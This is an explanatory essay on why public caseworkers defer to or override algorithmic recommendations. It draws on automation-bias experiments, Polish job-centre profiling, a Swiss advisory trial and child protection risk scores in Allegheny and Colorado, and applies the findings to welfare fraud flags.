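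Explaining the advice may not solve the problem. In the police experiment, adding a short reason to the advice raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and officers still preferred the location they expected. Selten and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

In an online experiment, 200 people estimated prices with an AI system's help. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer people adopting false recommendations, but explanations also had an opposing effect because they led people to think the system more competent and to shift some of the responsibility onto it. The effect of an explanation on a caseworker probably depends on whether she can check the reason it gives. She can check "Employer reported £800", but "similar claims were often fraudulent" may only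 make the flag sound more authoritative.

### When people must answer for their decisions

A vignette experiment removes most of the pressures that could make a caseworker afraid to disagree. The Dutch officers answered a survey and did not have to explain to a sergeant why they had ignored the system. A similar experiment with caseworkers would have no supervisor, backlog, performance appraisal or minister angry about fraud. Vignettes are therefore better at detecting misplaced trust than at ruling out blame avoidance. If caseworkers accepted bad flags in one, fear for their careers would be an unlikely cause, but caseworkers who overrode bad flags freely might still accept them at work.

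A single session also cannot show how caseworkers would behave after months of routine use. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems. Caseworkers might check each flag at first and stop once they had seen enough correct ones. With a system as imprecise as the invented agency's, they might equally become more sceptical.

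Some experiments make participants accountable for their performance, which is one of the pressures missing from other experiments. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit and found that those who felt accountable for their performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. A thesis by Wilkins cites later work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins adds that researchers have done surprisingly little work on how accountability operates between people and automated systems, as opposed to between people.

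The results were less encouraging with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly scenarios in which automated systems missed problems or gave wrong cues. Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Those who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments.

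Professional pilots may also feel accountable already, since a mistake in their normal work can kill people. If so, an experimenter's reminder would add little for them, although it might change how students behave. An agency that reminds caseworkers in a memo that they are responsible for every decision may likewise be telling them something they already know, without giving them more time to read the file.

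*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 undergraduates on a simulated military task of identifying targets with an automated aid. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable. People who expect to answer for their mistakes may therefore check a poor system more carefully. But if the students were split equally among the four combinations of reliability and accountability, each group had only 13, so the result needs repeating before an agency relies on it.

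These results need not contradict the argument that fear of blame makes deference more likely. The participants were accountable for their performance, which they could improve by checking the machine's advice. A caseworker who is accountable only for savings or missed frauds gets no such benefit from checking the file.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a paper about company managers, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla accept that accountability often leads people to put in more effort and make better decisions, but argue that decisions can get worse when people try to anticipate what a third party would prefer. A caseworker who knows that her manager values the new fraud system may follow its flags for that reason. An experiment could randomly assign caseworkers to two groups, telling one that a supervisor will check only the flagged claims they clear,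 and the other that the supervisor will check refusals just as closely. If fear of blame drives deference, the second group should override more of the wrong flags.

### Whom the public blames

Whether deference protects an official also depends on how other people react when a decision goes badly. Researchers in the United States asked members of the public about a judge choosing between prison and probation for a repeat drunk driver. In every version of the story, the judge chose probation and the man later killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and had either followed advice to give probation or rejected advice to imprison the driver.

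The experiment used two samples with 2,765 usable respondents in total. Compared with a judge who decided alone, a judge who followed the algorithm received about 9 points more blame on a scale converted to 0–100, and a judge who rejected its advice received about 6 points more. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge.

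The effects were small, and in a later sample of 1,423 people they shrank further and were no longer significant. The extra blame had no detectable effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge. Getting advice from an algorithm therefore probably made little difference to public blame, whether or not the judge followed it.

This counts against the idea that the public punishes officials especially harshly for mistakes they make after rejecting a recommendation. The closest equivalent here to Δ, the extra loss in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, is the judge's 6 points for rejecting the advice minus the 9 points for following it. That difference is slightly negative and may well be zero. If caseworkers cared only about public blame, a flag should not make them more afraid to pay.

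But the experiment did not test the mistake an overly deferential caseworker makes, which is to stop an honest claimant's money. The equivalent in a criminal case is imprisoning a driver who would never have offended again, and the researchers could not include it because nobody can observe it. In welfare the mistake can come to light, so an experimenter could ask the public to judge two caseworkers, one who cleared a flagged claim that proved fraudulent and one who refused a flagged claim that proved legitimate. If people blamed the second caseworker as much as the first, accepting flags would not protect caseworkers from public blame.

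Managers may also react differently from the public. In the later sample, people with the most trust in experts blamed a judge about 33% more than people with the least trust did when the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, and about 17% less when the judge had followed it. A manager who helped to buy a fraud-detection system may think more like the trusting respondents. If so, a caseworker could be right that deferring protects her from her manager, even if the public would blame her just as much. This is a guess, because the survey did not include managers.

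People who blamed the judge for following the algorithm often did so because they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. That belief accounted for about 66% of the extra blame, although the statistical method behind the estimate is open to dispute. Some respondents commented that judges hold the office and should make the decision themselves. This fits Elish's claim that the nearest person takes the blame for an automated system. Other research has found that observers, including managers, may overestimate how much a user contributed to an outcome and hold her responsible even when she was right to trust the machine.

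An explainable system may not protect the official from blame either. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that whether an AI system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. People blamed designers and users more when they considered fairness and harm. They might therefore blame a caseworker for an unfair decision that left a family without money, even if the software had given her a clear reason for its flag.

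Caseworkers must act before any of these people react, so their deference depends on the blame they expect. If they wrongly believe that a flag will protect them, they may follow it as often as they would if the protection were real. They may also fear legal or professional consequences more than public opinion. In an article in *The New Yorker*, a school therapist suggested that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI system's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable if he were wrong.

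## Studies inside benefit and employment offices

Polish job centres provide an unusual count of how often officials overruled a computer in their everyday work. In 2014 they began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with access to different kinds of help. Staff could either accept the result or change it and explain why. Caseworkers have much the same choice with a fraud flag, though the Polish system did not look for fraud.

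### What Polish counsellors did

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) describes a 24-item questionnaire that scored each person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness". The software filled in eight items from existing records, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. A counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview, and the scores determined which of three profiles the person was assigned. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about two thirds of people were assigned the second profile, which received the most resources, and about 30% the third, which was meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction. Job centres offered the third group very little, and the system had no appeal process.

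Counsellors could change a profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures. Many knew how to disagree, since 49.3% had changed a profile at least once. If these counsellors handled about half of the cases and made all the changes, they still changed only about 1.2% of their profiles.

A counsellor could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one she had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change. The ministry reported the 0.58% figure in a letter to the directors of labour offices, so they knew it was counting changes. AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason for the low figure, but adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

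Counsellors had little time for each person. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. Research for Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and on interviews with officials and unemployed people. In one understaffed office, an interview with a counsellor took about seven minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor can hardly form an independent view of someone's prospects in four minutes, let alone write a defence of it.

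Staff also had less work to do for people in the third profile. Counsellors met some of them only twice a year, while they might see people in the second profile every week. One counsellor called it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of the third group. To move someone from the third profile to the second, she would have had to justify the change and then hold more meetings. Offices with better results also received money that they could pay out as bonuses, which gave them a reason to concentrate on people likely to find work.

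Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. They attribute this reluctance partly to policy and to how offices were organised; misplaced trust in the computer does not explain it well. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, adds factors related to professionalism and technology, and observes that earlier research had focused on people's cognitive limitations.

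Offices also used the tool very differently. In many areas the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis. Staff sometimes adjusted a decision to suit what the unemployed person expected. A purely psychological bias would not obviously vary so much with local office culture, although offices might also differ in how much they encouraged staff to trust the tool.

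### Reading a low override rate

Counsellors would also have changed very few profiles if the computer had nearly always been right. To judge an override rate, we need to know how often the recommendations were wrong. If a share e of recommendations are wrong and workers override a share o, at least e − o of all cases are left with a mistake, even if every override corrects one.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Override rate | Uncorrected mistakes, at least |
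|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.58% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.58% | 4.42% |
| 80%, as at the invented fraud agency | 0.58% | 79.42% |

In the top row, the low override rate is no cause for concern. In the middle row, counsellors missed at least 88% of the computer's mistakes, and in the bottom row, review would be almost worthless. Readers therefore can't interpret an agency's override rate unless the agency also publishes the precision of its flags.

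Poland's error rate is hard to establish because nobody can look up a person's true employment potential, but there are good reasons to think it was well above 0.5%. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical method for measuring traits that nobody can observe directly. They had also fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than the results of their analysis.

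In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Yet override records show that staff agreed with the system in more than 99% of cases. Staff might agree with a tool they find useless because it only repeats what they already know, but that doesn't easily explain why so many centres wanted it changed. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019 after criticism from campaigners and auditors and a ruling by the Constitutional Court.

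A caseworker may leave a system's mistake uncorrected because she would have made the same mistake herself, rather than out of deference. Some counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. If the computer had already put a homeless man there, such a counsellor would have agreed for her own reasons. He would have lost access to most programmes whether she agreed or deferred, but if she agreed, giving her more time or a shorter override form would not have helped him.

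Override statistics also leave out the judgments counsellors make before the computer produces a result. When counsellors asked jobseekers what made it difficult to find work, they had to fit the reply to one of 22 listed answers, which did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the real problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was personal hygiene. If someone would accept a three-hour daily commute only for a good wage, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as being ready to commute.

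Counsellors also reworded confusing questions and sometimes skipped those they thought they could answer themselves. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked. A counsellor who had learned roughly how the scoring worked could therefore steer someone towards a profile without overriding the computer. The 2022 article reports that staff did work around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The quoted interviews show how they could do this but not how often they did.

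Such workarounds let a counsellor spare someone an unsuitable category, but they also let her shut out someone she disliked, and neither decision leaves a record of disagreement. The same could happen with fraud flags. If a caseworker corrected the cleaner's payroll entry so that the £400 gap disappeared, she would have used her judgement well, but the statistics might not show an override.

### A Swiss tool that caseworkers ignored

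Swiss caseworkers responded very differently to advice from a computer. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a randomised trial in 21 employment offices from early summer to December 2005. Caseworkers there decide whether to send an unemployed person on a programme such as a language course or subsidised work. A statistical tool predicted how many months of stable employment the person would have over the next year under each option. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a course in job-search skills.

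The tool ran on a website that marked the best options in green and the worst in red. The researchers advised caseworkers to choose one of the best options but left the decision to them. They gave 146 randomly chosen caseworkers access and withheld it from 137 others. They also calculated predictions for the second group's clients without showing anyone the results, so they could count how often those caseworkers chose what the tool would have recommended.

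The main results exclude Geneva, where caseworkers hardly opened the website and the random assignment appears to have broken down. Elsewhere, the programme chosen within 90 days matched the top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers, whether or not their caseworkers had access to the website. When the researchers counted any of the statistically best options as a match, the figure was 29% in both groups. Giving caseworkers access therefore had no detectable effect on their choices.

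Caseworkers viewed predictions for only 37% of the jobseekers in the group with access, and 21 caseworkers never viewed any. Such low use could have hidden an effect of viewing the predictions. If viewing a prediction raised the chance of following it by 10 percentage points, the rate for the whole group would rise by only about 3.7 points. Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the effect of viewing itself, and still found no consistent change. Among newly registered jobseekers in Basel, one estimate suggested that viewing made caseworkers 15 points less likely to follow the top recommendation. This was the only statistically significant result among many comparisons, and it was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for jobseekers' characteristics, so it may well be due to chance.

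Caseworkers without access to the tool made choices that differed clearly from its recommendations, so prior agreement does not explain why those with access ignored it. Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers who ignored it were overconfident in their own judgement, or unwilling to cooperate with a tool that might later restrict their freedom. The tool predicted employment over the next twelve months, and they may also have had other goals for their clients. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers, about 40% gave improving the client's personal situation as their main goal for people with few qualifications, 35% chose long-term reintegration into work and 25% chose rapid reintegration. A caseworker who wanted a course to restore a client's confidence had little reason to reject the course because it might delay a job.

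Earlier Swiss research had found that caseworkers selected programmes no more successfully than random allocation would have, so their independence from the computer does not mean they chose well. The trial could not show whether the tool would have done better, because caseworkers with access to it made the same choices as those without. The researchers also excluded anyone who said beforehand that they did not want to take part, so a national rollout might have met even more resistance.

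### Authority and consequences

The two tools placed very different demands on a worker who disagreed.

| | Poland | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Result if the worker ignores the advice | The computer's profile stands | The worker's own choice stands |
| Effort needed to depart from it | A typed justification | None |
| What the software recorded | Every changed profile | Every viewing of a prediction |
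| Force of the recommendation | The profile limited which programmes a person could enter | Advice only |
| Setting | National system | Temporary trial |

A busy Swiss caseworker could ignore the tool by not opening a web page, while a busy Polish counsellor had to take action to reject a profile. The same wish to avoid extra work would therefore lead Polish staff to accept the tool's output and Swiss staff to ignore it, even if Polish staff trusted computers no more than Swiss staff did. Recording also mattered less in Switzerland, because nobody threatened to hold caseworkers responsible for what they did with a prediction.

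These two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, because the countries, caseloads and decisions also differed. The measures are not equivalent either. Polish counsellors helped to produce the profile they later accepted, and there were only three possible profiles. The Swiss figures record whether a caseworker chose the recommended option out of six to eight, one of which was no programme. An agency could test the explanation directly by dropping the written justification requirement in randomly chosen offices and changing nothing else.

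Canada's experience suggests that staff may resist even purely advisory tools if they feel threatened by them. In the 1990s its government developed a system to help employment staff choose services while leaving them full discretion. The government never put it into use, partly because of concerns about data security and partly because frontline workers feared for their jobs during a reorganisation. Like the Polish counsellors' acceptance, which was not evidence of trust, this resistance was not evidence of careful judgement.

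There is a reasonable case for giving workers less discretion in some programmes. Since 1994, an American system has ranked new unemployment claimants by how likely they are to use up their benefits. It automatically refers them to re-employment services, starting with the most likely, until the places run out. Behncke and colleagues cite two evaluations. One estimated reductions in benefit receipt of up to half a week, and the other, which used random assignment in Kentucky, estimated a reduction of 2.2 weeks. Automatic referral also prevents caseworkers from favouring people they like.

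A mistaken referral to job-search help is usually much less serious than a mistaken accusation of fraud. Behncke and colleagues propose paying bonuses to caseworkers who follow recommendations during a pilot, so that evaluators can test whether the recommendations work. They accept that these bonuses may be inappropriate in a national system. In fraud control, they would penalise staff for clearing correct claims, as savings targets do.

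### Where fraud control differs

Fraud reviewers are usually closer to the Polish counsellor's position than to the Swiss caseworker's, because a payment may wait until they respond to the flag. Their agency also already suspects the claimant. Poland's ministry brought some of that suspicion into its job centres by advising counsellors to conceal the questionnaire, because people might lie to get help they were not entitled to. Its training manual also told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude did not match their answers. The 0.58% of profiles that counsellors changed may therefore include some changed out of distrust, so an override does not necessarily help the claimant.

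Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska connect this with research on checks of welfare recipients, published in 2009 by the French sociologist Vincent Dubois. In their summary, pressure to save money has shifted officials from checking documents towards judging people face to face, on the principle that everyone is suspected of cheating. The argument is about how officials judge claimants and doesn't measure how often they accept a fraud score. But it suggests that an inspector may not see a flag as a challenge to her own judgement. If she already expects people to cheat, she uses the flag only to decide where to look, and she may agree with it too readily out of her own suspicion rather than deference to the system.

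Gilman reports that Michigan's MiDAS system, with no human involvement, accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud over two years and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Adding a human reviewer might not have prevented much of this. If reviewers had overridden 0.58% of 40,000 accusations, the rate at which the Polish counsellors overrode profiles, they would have stopped 232, when about 37,200 were wrong.

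### How discretion wears away

An agency can keep caseworkers' formal power to override a system while making that power harder to use. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, reports that caseworkers must regularly adjust their work to new automated systems, which often change their tasks and responsibilities. The Polish studies document some ways these changes reduce discretion. Other ways are plausible in fraud control, but they are inferred from how the work is organised.

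In Poland, workers had to explain themselves in writing only when they disagreed with the system. That burden is well documented, and the ministry's own interview records show that workers also lacked time. Together, these pressures discourage workers from forming a different opinion and then from acting on it. A fraud office could reduce the imbalance by asking for equally detailed reasons when staff refuse a claim.

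Software can also shape an interview. In Poland, counsellors could record a person's circumstances only by choosing from a questionnaire's fixed answers. The profile appeared after they had entered those answers, so the Polish evidence does not show that a score changes the questions an official asks. In fraud control, the flag usually comes before the interview and could easily change the questions. An investigator who knows that a claim was flagged for undeclared earnings may ask about little else and take a hesitant answer as a sign of guilt. An agency could test this by having some investigators conduct the interview before learning why the system selected the claim.

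A worker may also keep searching a flagged file until she finds something wrong. This too is an inference, but it would matter because a long search can make a correct claim look wrong. For example, if each extra check on a correct claim had an independent 5% chance of turning up a discrepancy that looks like an error, such as an old address or a missing payslip, ten checks would turn up at least one in about 40% of correct claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

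At the invented agency, that would make about 1,600 of the 4,000 false positives look wrong. If reviewers also found all 1,000 claims that really were wrong, the system's apparent precision would rise from 20% to 52%. Each reviewer could honestly say she had examined the file and found a problem. Reviewers could find out how many of those problems were ordinary untidiness by searching just as hard through a random sample of unflagged claims.

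The loss of skill is the least certain step. Caseworkers learn to judge claims partly by finding out which of their judgements were right, and often they don't find out even without a computer. Behncke and colleagues point out that Swiss caseworkers see relatively few clients and often do not learn what happens to them after they leave the employment office. A fraud reviewer who accepts every flag learns even less, because she makes no prediction of her own to compare with the result. After several years she may have good reason to doubt her judgement, even though the system has become no more accurate. An agency could check for this by regularly asking staff to assess claims with known answers before they see the system's result, then telling them which ones they got wrong.

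## Risk scores in child protection: records, a field trial and interviews

Child protection offices hold the best records of what public caseworkers do with a risk score. Researchers have compared decisions on correct and faulty scores, randomly given some staff access to a score, and transcribed meetings where staff discussed one. The stakes differ from those in fraud control because a missed case can mean a child's death. The score is also meant to predict harm rather than dishonesty. It does so by predicting later events, such as the agency placing a child in foster care, which its developers treat as a sign of serious harm.

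Child protection workers departed from their risk scores quite often, although they should defer more than fraud reviewers if fear of blame drives deference. After a child dies, an inquiry is likely to look for whoever closed the file, and that person would find it hard to justify closing it despite a high score.

### The Allegheny tool

In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on its child maltreatment hotline. Hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version. One model predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years of an investigation. Another predicted whether someone would report the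 child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each model produced a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the report.

The call worker gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then read the report, saw the score and made the final decision. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or above, the tool showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. The supervisor could still screen the report out, but had to document the reasons.

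From August 2016 to May 2018, 29.3% of children in reports where staff had a choice met that threshold, and supervisors screened out 21.0% of them. Polish counsellors, who also had to justify disagreement in writing, changed only 0.58% of their profiles. The extra burden of disagreeing was probably smaller in Allegheny, since a supervisor reviewed every report anyway and the call worker was not solely responsible for the decision. The 21% override rate does not show whether supervisors overrode the right cases.

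### What happened when the score was wrong

For more than a year, a technical fault made some of the tool's database queries wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Call workers did not know about the fault, but they could still find the correct history in the records. The fault later allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare the scores workers had seen with recalculated ones. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out cases that the law required the county to investigate.

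Even when the screen showed the same score, workers investigated families whose score was correct at a different rate from families whose score was wrong. For example, two families might both appear with a score of 12 when one of them should have scored 18. If workers had relied only on the screen, the two rates would have matched over many such pairs.

| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Shown score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
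| Shown score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers were about twice as likely to screen in a family with a middling score if the tool had understated the family's risk. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the screen-in rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers chose well. After visiting families with a displayed score of 11–15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

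Workers did take the tool into account. The county screened in about 45% of all reports both before and after it introduced the tool, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% for reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label.

This is stronger evidence than an override rate because it separates good recommendations from bad ones. If workers had overridden 34% of mandatory labels at random, they would have screened in 66% of the mistaken ones. They screened in 57% for investigation, which is only modestly better. Not all of these were cases of deference, since workers screened in 45% of ordinary reports and would have investigated some of these families anyway.

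The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They may simply have read the family's history, as they did before the tool existed, and given it more weight than the score. The outcome for the family is the same either way, but this explanation suggests that workers could compensate because they could see the facts missing from the score. They would find it harder to notice a model giving too much weight to a correct fact.

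Some of the recalculated scores may also include facts that the county learned later, such as a change in who was suspected of the abuse. An investigation could uncover such facts, which would make the original score look too low in the cases staff had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later facts affected scores less than the faulty queries did.

### Errors in the direction of suspicion

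For fraud control, the more important mistake is a score that is too high. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined 14,475 reports from the period of the fault. They compared reports with the same displayed score, adjusting for the allegations, family, month and supervisor. Workers were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report when its score was too low than when it was correct, but only 4 points less likely when its score was too high.

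The first gap was 27 points after adjusting only for the shown score. It fell to 16 after also adjusting for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 after adding the allegations and family details.

Cheng and Chouldechova describe scores that are too high as potentially "sticky", because workers may find the error harder to recognise or may prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed case. Workers can also act more easily on a missing record of past abuse than on an unexplained high score, which leaves them looking for something that isn't there.

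A false positive in fraud control is an error of this sticky kind. Suppose reviewers at the invented agency refused 70% of the flagged claims that were wrong and 66% of those that were correct. They would turn away 2,640 of the 4,000 honest claimants who were flagged. The reviewers might be very good at spotting fraud the system had missed, but the agency would rarely notice, because unflagged claims don't reach reviewers.

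Workers who had done the job before the tool arrived followed the score somewhat less closely than regular staff hired afterwards. With each extra point on the score, the chance of screening in a report rose by 0.8 percentage points among the experienced workers and 1.1 among the newer staff. From the lowest score to the highest, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for the experienced workers and 21 for the newer staff. The newer staff may have relied on the score more because they never learned to work without it, or because they were new. They were no worse at compensating for the fault, which is evidence against the idea that the tool had already eroded their skill.

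### A randomised trial in Colorado

A field experiment can show what a score adds more cleanly than the Allegheny records can. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran one in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers, each led by a supervisor, met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The first time a household came up, a computer randomly assigned it to have its scores shown to the team or hidden. The household kept that assignment in any later reports.

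The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted a child's removal from home within two years. It drew mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it, and staff who didn't look faced no professional repercussions. The teams' notes recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

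Access to the score did not change the share of families the teams investigated, which stayed at about 30%. Nor did it make them noticeably more likely to investigate high-scoring children. A team could have good reasons not to investigate a high-scoring child. State law might not treat the new allegation as abuse or neglect, or the county might have investigated the child recently. It had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

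The teams did choose different families when they could see the score. The children they screened out later had fewer hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. Investigators found injuries more often among the children the teams screened in, an increase of 5 percentage points from a base of 6%. The teams also mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which let the team give more attention to the new allegation.

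Children in the group with visible scores did somewhat better overall. They had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just meets that standard. This difference is about a ninth of the gap between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and those it did not. The trial found no clear effect on later reports or removals, so the case for a benefit depends heavily on the hospital data.

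### Would more deference have helped?

The teams might have done even better by following the score more closely. Grimon and Mills found that, in the group with hidden scores, children who had the maximum score of 20 but were screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring the teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 could have reached many children in danger.

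In the group with visible scores, the equivalent figure was only 0.1. The teams were already finding most of the high-scoring children who later came to harm, so deferring slightly more to the score was not expected to bring a significant benefit. It would also have required the county to pay for extra investigations.

This estimate does not rule out a modest benefit. The difference between the two groups at a score of 20 has a p-value of 0.07, and nobody randomised a mandatory rule. Grimon and Mills could not directly test a rule of investigating only the highest-scoring 30% of children, because the law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. They estimated its effect instead and found that, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the rule would have done no better than teams that could see the score.

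An earlier draft reported that access to the score slightly weakened the link between scores and investigations. The authors withdrew that result after tracing it to 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups that never used the tool. The remaining evidence does not show workers either obeying the score or rejecting it.

### What teams said about the scores

The trial's notes record little of how people argued about a score. Fuller evidence comes from *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), which studied transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas, another Colorado county. The meetings covered 207 reports. The county had chosen at random which teams could see a score, and those teams were told to discuss the report and reach a view before looking at the score.

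Scores in the middle of the scale had little influence. A worker who saw a 12 said, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." Teams paid more attention to very high or very low scores, particularly when these supported what they had already decided. When a score matched their view, they noted the agreement and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question it. The Dutch police officers similarly trusted advice more when it matched what they expected.

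When a score contradicted their judgment, teams looked for flaws in it. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it left out the context. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool did not use the new report, but others were guesses. Workers had three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. A team that rejects a score because it misunderstands the tool is acting independently, but it is not necessarily judging the case well.

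The transcripts contain only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards investigation. A score of 16 led one team to reconsider ambiguous evidence of physical abuse, and a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about screening out an allegation of sexual abuse. In another meeting, workers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to screen out a report "because of the score". That is direct evidence of the pressure that theories of blame predict, but it is one remark in 41 meetings. Staff knew that researchers were recording them, and might have been more open about such fears in private.

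A statistical test also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but with so few reports, it could have missed one. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with a ten-point higher score lowering the odds of an investigation or raising them by nearly 80%. Eiermann and colleagues report that in the county's larger trial, workers who saw scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases, which fits the two changed decisions.

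### How staff explained their disagreements

Interviews suggest that workers in Allegheny disagreed with the tool for similar reasons. In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed nine call workers and four supervisors and then interviewed them. Staff described weighing everything they knew about a family and adjusting for the tool's limitations.

These judgements affected Black and white families differently. If the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else, it would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. Staff actually screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, which cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 9. In the Dutch experiment on selective adherence, by contrast, participants were more willing to follow a negative prediction when it was about someone from a minority.

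The 20-point gap, however, comes from a hypothetical rule, and few other cut-offs would have produced a gap as large. Before the county had the tool, the gap in its staff's decisions was 11.3 points, so they improved only slightly on their own record. The researchers also showed interviewees charts comparing the tool's recommendations with staff decisions and asked what they thought. Seeing that they had reduced a racial disparity may have led interviewees to give a flattering account of how they did it.

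Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was better than workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but that workers had other goals, such as responding to the danger described in the call. Cheng and Chouldechova cite research by Saxena and Guha that attributes tension between caseworkers and algorithms partly to mismatched resources and incentives. A worker may therefore reject even a score she thinks is accurate because it serves a goal she does not share.

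### What carries over to fraud flags

Public officials can clearly disagree with a risk score, even when a mistake could be terrible, so we should be cautious about treating deference as a fixed weakness of human psychology. But conditions in these child protection offices were unusually favourable to disagreement, and fraud reviewers lack several of them.

In both Allegheny and Douglas, workers formed a view before they saw the score. A fraud reviewer usually sees a claim because a system has flagged it, so she starts out suspicious. Child protection teams were most dismissive of middling scores, but a fraud reviewer sees few of these because the system filters out most claims below a high threshold.

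Child protection staff also had information that the tool lacked. They had the caller's account, and in Allegheny they could open the family's records and see what the faulty queries had missed. A fraud reviewer may not have this advantage unless she can contact the claimant or employer. If she had no time to ring the cleaner's payroll office, for example, she would have to judge that claim on the same two figures the computer used.

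A prediction of harm is also easier to disagree with politely than a fraud flag. A social worker can accept that a child with a score of 19 has a high chance of entering foster care and still conclude that this week's allegation does not justify an investigation. A fraud reviewer has to decide whether the claim is wrong, which is what the flag is meant to indicate. If she clears the claim, she implies that the system made a mistake, which may be harder to defend to a manager who relies on it.

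Time probably helped, though not in a simple way. Allegheny calls took an average of 25 to 35 minutes to handle, while a reviewer at the invented agency had 18. Douglas teams spent only about 12 minutes on a report, but a team of five would have used an hour of staff time, and no member would have had to defend the decision alone.

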